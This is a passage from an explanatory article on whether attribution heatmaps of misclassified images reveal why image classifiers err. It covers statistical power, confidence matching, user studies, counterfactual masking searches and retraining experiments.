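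| Comparison | Errors | Correct predictions | Smallest detectable difference | Additional area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 500 | 9,500 | 0.13 | 7% |
| One class, out-of-fold | 300 | 4,700 | 0.17 | 9% |
| One class | 50 | 950 | 0.41 | 23% |
| Cats predicted as dogs | 6 | 950 | 1.15 | 77% |

With six errors, the test will usually miss all but very large differences. Adding more correct predictions would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the errors. With 50 errors, even an unlimited number of correct predictions would lower the smallest detectable difference only from 0.41 to 0.40. Using only a single subsample of 50 correct predictions, however, would raise it to 0.56.

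These figures apply to averages of a single number per heatmap, such as entropy. The power to detect clusters or differences in whole heatmaps depends on the type of difference, and simulation is the best way to estimate it. For example, the analyst can add an artificial spot to some of the heatmaps in a subsample of 50 correct predictions and check how often the test detects it.

### When the difference is not significant

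A p-value of 0.23 does not show that errors and correct predictions are equally structured. Suppose the average entropy of the 50 errors is 0.1 standard deviations higher than that of the 950 correct predictions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.38, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with errors that are considerably more scattered.

To show that two groups are similar, an analyst needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the analyst sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The analyst then tests separately whether the difference is above the margin's lower limit and below its upper limit. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between those limits.

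With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, the 50 errors are too few to pass this test. The 90% interval extends about 0.24 in each direction, so it would cross the margin even if the observed difference were zero. The analyst would need about 225 errors and 19 times as many correct predictions to have an 80% chance of passing when there is no real difference. The 500 errors from all classes are enough, because they narrow the interval to about 0.08 in each direction.

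### Matching on confidence

A difference that is too large to be sampling noise may still come from confidence, which is usually lower for errors. The analyst can check this by drawing subsamples of correct predictions with the same distribution of confidence as the errors. Suppose the heatmaps have these average entropies:

| Confidence | Errors | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 9.0 (30 images) | 9.0 (95 images) |
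| 70% or more | 8.5 (20 images) | 8.5 (855 images) |
| All images | 8.80 | 8.55 |

Without matching, the errors' average entropy is higher by 0.25, or about half a standard deviation. Each matched subsample would contain 30 of the 95 low-confidence correct predictions and 20 of the other correct predictions. Its average entropy would be about 8.8, the same as the errors', so the difference would disappear.

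The difference may arise because the attribution method gives more scattered heatmaps whenever the network's confidence is low. If so, we can't use the difference to explain why the network made these errors.

But a real error mechanism could also produce the same figures. As in the earlier example of the cat on a lead, a second object in the photograph could lower the confidence and receive part of the heatmap's score. If such objects changed the prediction in the 30 low-confidence errors but not in the 95 correct predictions, matching would remove the difference even though they caused both the errors and the scattered heatmaps.

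The analyst should therefore report the results with and without matching. If the difference remains after matching, confidence alone cannot explain it. If the difference disappears, the cause could be the method or an error mechanism that lowers confidence. Covering the second object, as in the earlier example, would help distinguish these two causes.

Matching on confidence can also reveal a difference. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) studied a classifier that lists several possible classes when it is uncertain. Across 1,000 scans of organs, longer lists were associated with lower entropy in the Grad-CAM heatmaps (rank correlation −0.30). If errors in such a system have low confidence, their heatmaps should be more compact for that reason alone, which could hide a mechanism that makes them more scattered. Matching would probably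 also widen the gap in the CIFAR-10 result from *Overinterpretation*, where errors had smaller sufficient pixel sets despite lower confidence.

There may be too few correct predictions to match with the errors. If a network's confidence is accurate, about half of its predictions at 50% confidence are correct, which leaves only about one correct prediction for each error. Repeated subsamples of the correct predictions would then contain mostly the same images. The analyst can use wider ranges of confidence or fit a statistical model that includes confidence as a variable, but the statistical model relies on assumptions about how entropy changes with confidence.

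### Checking whether the images are responsible

Explanations of misclassified images may look unstructured simply because the images are more cluttered. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) compares heatmaps for mammograms of different breast densities, using two controls that would also work for misclassified images.

The first is a map made without a classifier, by subtracting a strongly blurred copy of the image from a slightly blurred one and keeping the positive values. This marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings. An analyst can compare these maps between errors and correct predictions in the same way as the attribution heatmaps. If the maps differ as much as the heatmaps do, the images alone may explain the difference between the heatmaps.

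The second control is to recompute the heatmaps with random weights, as *FedXCrop* did. If a difference remains, it does not depend on anything the network learned. In both controls, the analyst has to keep the original split between errors and correct predictions, because a network with random weights would make different errors.

### The closest published comparison

No published study appears to compare heatmaps of errors with heatmaps of correct predictions from subsamples matched for size, class and confidence, although one may exist in the medical literature. The closest is *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* by Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026). They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at a second American hospital and at two hospitals in Vietnam.

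The networks check each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, and flag those that score above a threshold. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, so there were many errors to analyze. Before the analysis, Chapagai and colleagues predicted that heatmaps of wrong flags would be less concentrated on the chest than those of correct flags. They measured concentration as enrichment, the share of the heatmap's score inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies.

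The table shows the results for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM. Here, an AUROC above 0.5 means correct flags tend to have higher values than wrong ones. The confidence measure is the score's distance from the threshold.

| Test images | Wrong flags | AUROC of enrichment | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 5,908 of 9,296 | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Second American hospital | 226 of 480 | 0.487 | 0.607 |
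| Vietnamese hospitals | 656 of 1,160 | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At the training hospital, the 95% confidence interval for enrichment was 0.468 to 0.502. If enrichment is roughly normally distributed, wrong flags were at most 0.11 standard deviations more concentrated than correct ones and at most 0.01 less concentrated. This would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. For the vision transformer, the interval was 0.509 to 0.539, so the difference was statistically significant but very small.

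Much of the apparently clear difference in the Vietnamese result probably comes from the mix of findings. When Chapagai and colleagues compared wrong and correct flags for the same finding, the median AUROC was only 0.53. Enrichment was significantly better than chance in three of 20 combinations of finding and test set. However, some combinations had as few as 20 correct and 20 wrong flags, which gives 80% power to detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

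They tested whether enrichment helps identify errors when confidence is already known, although they did not match flags on confidence. They added enrichment to a detector that used confidence and how much the prediction changed when they mirrored the image. This never significantly raised the AUROC for wrong flags, and the confidence intervals exclude an improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. Enrichment and confidence were almost unrelated among the flags, so overlap between them does not explain why enrichment added so little.

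Contrary to expectation, DenseNet-121's heatmaps were more concentrated on the chest for findings it missed than for findings it correctly left unflagged. Chapagai and colleagues interpret the missed findings as near misses, in which the evidence was strong but fell just short of the threshold.

This is good evidence that heatmaps of errors need not be more scattered, but a heatmap can be scattered within the chest and still have high enrichment, and the study did not measure whether heatmaps of errors share patterns. At the training hospital, the labels came from automatic analysis of radiology reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong were probably correct. Chapagai and colleagues did resample by patient where they could.

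### From results to likely causes

The table lists what different patterns of results suggest. Several causes can be present at once, so removing one may shrink a difference without eliminating it.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Errors resemble matched subsamples, and the curves against n coincide | Sampling noise is enough, although a small sample may hide a real difference |
| An equivalence test succeeds | Any difference in that statistic is too small to matter, but errors and correct predictions may share a misleading cue |
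| Single maps are similar, but errors have less in common at every n; sorting them by confusion pair removes the gap | Mixing of different kinds of error |
| The same gap remains after sorting | Several causes within each confusion pair, or errors with little in common |
| Single maps of errors are more scattered, but not after matching on confidence | An effect of the attribution method, or an error mechanism that also lowers confidence |
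| The difference also appears in maps made without a classifier | More cluttered or otherwise unusual images among the errors |
| The difference disappears after removing images with doubtful labels | Wrong or ambiguous labels |
| The difference remains after all these checks and appears again in new errors | A real difference in what the network relied on, which altering the images can test |

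## Does a different heatmap show why the model was wrong?

A different heatmap does not by itself show why the model was wrong. A reliable difference between the heatmaps of errors and correct predictions shows that the scores fall in different places, but the network might make the same prediction even if the highlighted part of the image changed. In two user studies, people who saw heatmaps were no better at spotting or explaining wrong predictions than people who did not. Altering the image or the training data gives more direct evidence because it tests whether the prediction depends on the suspected cause.

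### Spotting wrong predictions

In the user study in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, 320 people saw photographs with the class that a ResNet-34 network had predicted, and decided whether each prediction was right. About half judged ImageNet pictures and the rest judged dog breed pictures. Everyone saw the network's confidence. One group got no further information, three groups also saw a heatmap, and one also saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class.

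Two of the three heatmap groups saw attribution heatmaps, made with either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation. Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high. The third group saw the output of a salient object detector, a network that marks the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

The table shows how often people judged correctly on 150 wrong and 150 correct predictions from each dataset.

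| Shown besides the confidence | ImageNet errors | ImageNet correct | Dog errors | Dog correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.8% | 85.6% | 41.7% | 75.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 59.4% | 89.1% | 39.5% | 77.9% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 60.3% | 86.7% | 32.5% | 79.0% |
| Salient object detector | 60.4% | 83.8% | 46.2% | 71.2% |
| Similar training images | 63.3% | 89.3% | 33.0% | 79.6% |

On the ImageNet errors, the 1.4-point gap between Grad-CAM and confidence alone could easily be due to chance. Each group gave about 300 answers on these images, so the difference has a standard error of roughly 4 points. The object detector's maps contain no information about how the classifier reached its answer, yet people did as well with them as with Grad-CAM.

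Grad-CAM helped overall on ImageNet. After weighting the images to match their frequency in the full dataset, the study estimated accuracy at 88.8% with Grad-CAM and 84.8% with confidence alone. But the whole gain came from correct predictions, which people accepted more often when they saw a heatmap. On the model's errors, accuracy weighted the same way was about 61% with Grad-CAM and 62% without.

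With dogs, people spotted fewer than half of the errors, which is worse than chance. According to *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation often highlighted the dog's entire face, which made wrong predictions persuasive. The object detector marked the whole body or irrelevant areas, so people rejected more predictions, whether right or wrong. A tidy heatmap therefore doesn't show that a prediction is right, and people can distrust an untidy one for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

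The network's confidence probably influenced people more than the heatmaps did. On ImageNet, people spotted about 78% of the errors the network made with confidence below 30%, but only 40% to 43% of those it made with confidence of at least 80%, with or without Grad-CAM. Some of the confident errors may have had doubtful labels, in which case people were right to accept the prediction.

### Guessing the wrong label

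In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) tested whether heatmaps help people understand an error they already know about. They showed online workers an ImageNet picture with its correct label and told them an algorithm had misclassified it. The workers then tried to pick the network's answer from five options, four of which were random wrong classes. Some workers also saw five visualisations of the same prediction, made with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and three settings of Extremal Perturbation.

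In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 73% of the time with the heatmaps and 81% without them. The two conditions used different pictures, and many workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 pictures in both conditions, with different workers in each. Accuracy was again lower with the heatmaps, at 63% compared with 73% without them.

Shen and Huang also sorted the errors by their apparent cause. These are the results of the second experiment.

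| Apparent cause | Pictures | With heatmaps | Without heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network relied on part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| Network chose another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| Network relied on the background or scene | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| Wrong label | 6 | 67% | 77% |

The result for backgrounds is surprising, because a heatmap should be most useful when the network relied on something other than the object. But there were only 18 such pictures, and Shen and Huang assigned the causes by looking at the images, without testing whether those causes were correct.

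The task may also have favoured workers without heatmaps. Because the other options were random, workers could often find the right one by choosing the class that looked most like the object. Five visualisations on one page may have distracted them from doing this. The experiments are good evidence that this combination of heatmaps did not help ordinary users, but a specialist with a single, well-chosen heatmap might do better.

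### Networks with planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created faulty networks to find out which faults heatmaps reveal. For one fault, they trained a network on pictures in which every bird was set against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of pictures showing only sky or bamboo as the animal paired with that background, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. Most of the heatmap methods they tested also gave the background high scores.

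The heatmaps were much worse at revealing wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a training set of birds and dogs. They then compared heatmaps of the same training image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and one with the flipped label. For every method, the two heatmaps had a structural similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

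This does not quite show that the networks went wrong while relying on the same evidence. The network with flipped labels was 93.2% accurate on its training set. If this figure counts the flipped labels as correct, and nearly all the remaining errors were on images with flipped labels, the network still predicted the true class for about two thirds of those images, and its heatmaps for them should look normal.

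Structural similarity can also be high when two heatmaps rank the pixels completely differently. In another test, Adebayo and colleagues computed gradient heatmaps for pictures of clothing, using one network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits. The structural similarity was 0.70, but the rank correlation between the pixel scores was 0.001. So two heatmaps that look alike may come from networks that work very differently.

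In the same paper, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. With three heatmap methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal network and 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the second network's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

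They rejected the network trained with flipped labels more firmly (medians of 1, 2 and 1), but mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people might rely less on the predicted labels in a task they know nothing about.

### Removing regions until the prediction changes

A more direct way to test a proposed cause is to remove it from the picture. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, introduced a method called SEDC-T that searches for regions whose removal makes the network predict the labelled class. It works as follows:

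1. Divide the picture into segments, for example by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
2. Replace each segment in turn, for instance with the average colour of the picture, and record the class scores.
3. Select the replacement that does most to raise the score of the labelled class relative to that of the predicted class.
4. Try adding each of the other segments to the selection, and continue from the best combination found so far until the network predicts the labelled class.

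Vermeire and Martens applied SEDC-T to 30 pictures of tigers that a MobileNet V2 network had classified as tiger cats, and it found a solution for 29. In the two examples they show, the segments covered parts of the tiger, not the background. By contrast, in pictures of a beacon classified as a missile, the method selected clouds that resemble a missile's exhaust.

They also ran a larger test on 2,121 errors from 20 ImageNet classes, with a limit of 15 seconds per picture. The network switched to the labelled class in 1,831 cases, or 86%. Many of the failures involved pictures that fit both labels. For example, SEDC-T failed on 36 of the 57 pictures labelled "mouse" (the computer kind) that the network had classified as "desk". These pictures showed both objects, and the mouse was small. In a similar picture, the network did not predict "mouse" even after the researchers had removed everything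 except the mouse.

A successful search shows that the prediction for this picture depends on the selected segments, at least with this kind of replacement. We can learn little about errors from the success rate alone, because removing enough of almost any picture will change the predicted class. In another experiment, the version of the method without a target class changed the prediction for all 100 cat pictures.

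The size of the area that the search has to remove is more informative. An analyst could compare it with the area removed when the same search is run on correct predictions of similar confidence, with the second-place class as the target. Random segments of the same area would not be a fair comparison, because the search has already picked the most effective of many combinations. If the search has to remove about 8% of the picture in both groups, the errors depend no more on a small region than the correct predictions do. If it removes 3% for errors and 8% for correct predictions, small misleading details are a more plausible cause of the errors.

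### Revealing evidence for either class

One can also start with a blank picture and reveal its regions one at a time. The insertion score is the average probability of the explained class as the visible area grows from nothing to the whole picture. It is high if a few regions are enough to give that class a high probability.

*Less is More* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to look for evidence of the labelled class in misclassified pictures. Its method, LIMA, usually divides a picture into 49 regions and adds them one at a time, choosing the region that most improves a combined objective. This objective mainly rewards regions that support the class when visible and weaken it when hidden. To save time, LIMA also sets aside the least useful regions at each step.

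Across 2,000 ImageNet errors by CLIP ViT-L, a large version of CLIP, the insertion score for the labelled class averaged 0.479, compared with 0.183 for RISE. When the regions came from Segment Anything, a segmentation program, the highest confidence in the labelled class averaged 64% with at most a quarter of the picture visible.

The model had therefore often learned to recognise the labelled object, but something else in the full picture outweighed it. Chen and colleagues call the revealed regions counterfactual evidence and do not claim to have identified the cause of the error. If a picture shows both a desk and a mouse, revealing only the mouse should produce the prediction "mouse", but "desk" is still a reasonable answer for the whole picture.

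They also compared 1,000 errors with 1,000 correct predictions from another model, ImageBind. Among the errors, adding a region more often lowered the class score by more than 0.5. But if they explained the labelled class, as in their other tests on errors, that choice partly causes the difference. The labelled class must score below the wrong class once the whole image is visible, so any high score it reaches before then must fall again.

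In *PhaseWin*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence of both classes. Ordinary greedy search tests every remaining region at each step. PhaseWin does this only at the start of each phase, then discards or postpones the weak regions and concentrates on the most promising. On CLIP ViT-L/14, it ran the model about 870 to 1,050 times per picture instead of about 1,750, with slightly lower insertion scores.

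The table shows PhaseWin's insertion scores for 5,000 correct predictions and 2,000 errors per model.

| Model | Correct predictions | Errors, predicted class | Errors, labelled class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.799 | 0.642 | 0.429 |
| CLIP RN101 | 0.598 | 0.426 | 0.219 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.767 | 0.631 | 0.387 |

An insertion score is an average probability, so it is lower when the model is less confident in the class, even if the same share of the picture is decisive. The lower scores for errors therefore do not necessarily mean that their evidence is more scattered. Dividing each average by the average highest probability reached during insertion roughly corrects for this. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the corrected scores are 0.83 for correct predictions and 0.73 for the predicted class of errors, so a smaller gap remains. The model may need more regions to reach its wrong answer, or the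 probability of the wrong class may fall again when evidence for the right one appears.

The choice of attribution method accounts for part of the original gap. With plain gradients, the insertion score for CLIP ViT-L/14 is 41% lower for errors than for correct predictions (0.261 compared with 0.440). With RISE it is 35% lower, and with PhaseWin only 20%. The methods rank in the same order for the other two models. Many errors therefore have fairly compact evidence that a standard heatmap ranks poorly. However, PhaseWin has an advantage in this comparison because its search optimises much the same quantity that the insertion score measures.

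Comparing the two searches can suggest where the conflict lies in a misclassified picture. In the earlier example of a cat on a lead, the search for "dog" should reveal the lead early, and the search for "cat" should reveal the cat's head early. If both reveal the head first, the network has probably misidentified the animal itself.

### How masking can mislead

Masking a region removes evidence, but it also adds a patch that was not in the original picture. When Vermeire and Martens replaced two segments near a chihuahua's nose with the average colour, the network predicted "French bulldog". They suggest the nose distinguishes the two breeds. The patch itself might have looked like a bulldog's flat face, although other kinds of replacement also pointed to the nose.

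In another picture, blurring a man's name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck changed the prediction from "military uniform" to "mask". Removing medals seems unlikely to provide evidence of a mask, so the blur itself may have created some.

Pictures with only a few visible regions are even less like the training images. A black background leaves a sharp outline around the visible part, and the network may respond to that outline. High confidence in a small region doesn't show that the network is using sensible evidence either, because tiny sets of pixels were enough for confident predictions on CIFAR-10.

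An analyst can guard against this by repeating the test with several replacements, such as the average colour, blur and a patch of background from elsewhere in the picture. Vermeire and Martens expect blur to work well when fine detail matters but less well when shapes and edges decide the class. Most replacements that remove a real cause should have a similar effect.

Another useful check is to search for a class unrelated to the picture. If revealing a quarter of a cat photograph can raise "cat" to 64% but "truck" only to 5%, the search has found real evidence of a cat, but the high "cat" score means very little if the search can also raise "truck" to 50%.

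### From one picture to a kind of error

SEDC-T, LIMA and PhaseWin each explain one image at a time. The 29 tigers are more informative as a group, because they belong to the same confusion pair. But even if the search selects the head in most of them, this could mean that networks generally rely on the head to recognise tigers, including the ones they classify correctly.

A suspected cause of many errors can be tested on images the network classifies correctly. If leads make the network mistake cats for dogs, adding a lead to a correctly classified image of a cat should sometimes produce the same error. This test does not require many errors. The ten-class test set has 950 correctly classified cats, even if only six of the 50 misclassified ones were mistaken for dogs.

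Suppose an analyst pastes a lead onto all 950 cat pictures, and the network now classifies 95 of them as dogs. Pasting any object onto a picture may cause some errors, so the analyst also tries a ribbon of the same size in the same position, and the network classifies 19 of the pictures as dogs. The lead therefore causes errors in about 8% of the pictures, beyond those caused by pasting itself. This shows that a lead can make the network mistake a cat for a dog, but not that leads caused the six original errors. The analyst could test that by covering the lead in those six pictures.

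The analyst can also have the network classify pictures that contain only the suspected cue, as in the test with empty skies and bamboo forests. If the network classifies most pictures of a lead without an animal as "dog", it has learned to associate leads with that label. However, the analyst should also check how often it predicts "dog" for other small objects on the same background, in case "dog" is its default answer.

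The same tests can check whether a cluster of errors, such as the cats on lawns described earlier, has a common cause. The analyst can put other cats on lawns and count the new errors. There may be none, even if all the heatmaps in the cluster highlight the grass.

### Changing the training data

Altering pictures shows what a trained network responds to. An analyst has to alter the training data to find out where the network learned this. Adebayo and colleagues did this when they put the birds and dogs on matching backgrounds. They knew the cause in advance, whereas someone investigating ordinary errors has to guess the cause and then remove it.

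Heatmaps are little help in finding the relevant training images. Influence functions may work better, because they rank training images by their estimated effect on a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues call their initial results with this approach promising. But the rankings are only estimates, and retraining without the highly ranked images is a stronger test.

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 cats in the test set are on leads, and the network classifies 12 of them as dogs. The analyst removes the dogs on leads from the training set and trains a new network, which classifies four of the 40 cats as dogs. The new network corrects nine of the original errors and makes one new error. If retraining made no difference on average, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time.

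A retraining experiment should compare the number of errors, not just follow the original 12 pictures. In the earlier example of five seeds, about 40% of the errors would disappear after retraining on the same data, and a similar number of new ones would appear. So the disappearance of one particular error is very weak evidence that the removed images caused it.

The analyst also needs a control network, trained after removing the same number of randomly chosen dog pictures. A network trained on fewer dogs may predict "dog" less often, which would reduce the errors on cats with or without leads. If the control network still misclassifies about 12 of the 40 cats, leads are a better explanation than the smaller number of dog pictures. Training each version with several seeds would show how much the results vary.

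Fine-tuning the original network on the reduced training set takes less compute than training a new one, but a negative result is harder to interpret because the original network already associates leads with dogs, and brief further training may not undo this. Fine-tuning may also change other predictions, so the control network should receive the same amount of it.

Even a clear result may not identify the exact cause. Dogs on leads are mostly outdoors, so removing their pictures also removes many pictures of streets and parks. If the cats on leads were photographed in similar places, the background could have caused the errors. Removing outdoor pictures of dogs without leads would help to separate the effect of the lead from that of the background. If this has little effect on the errors, the lead is the more likely cause.
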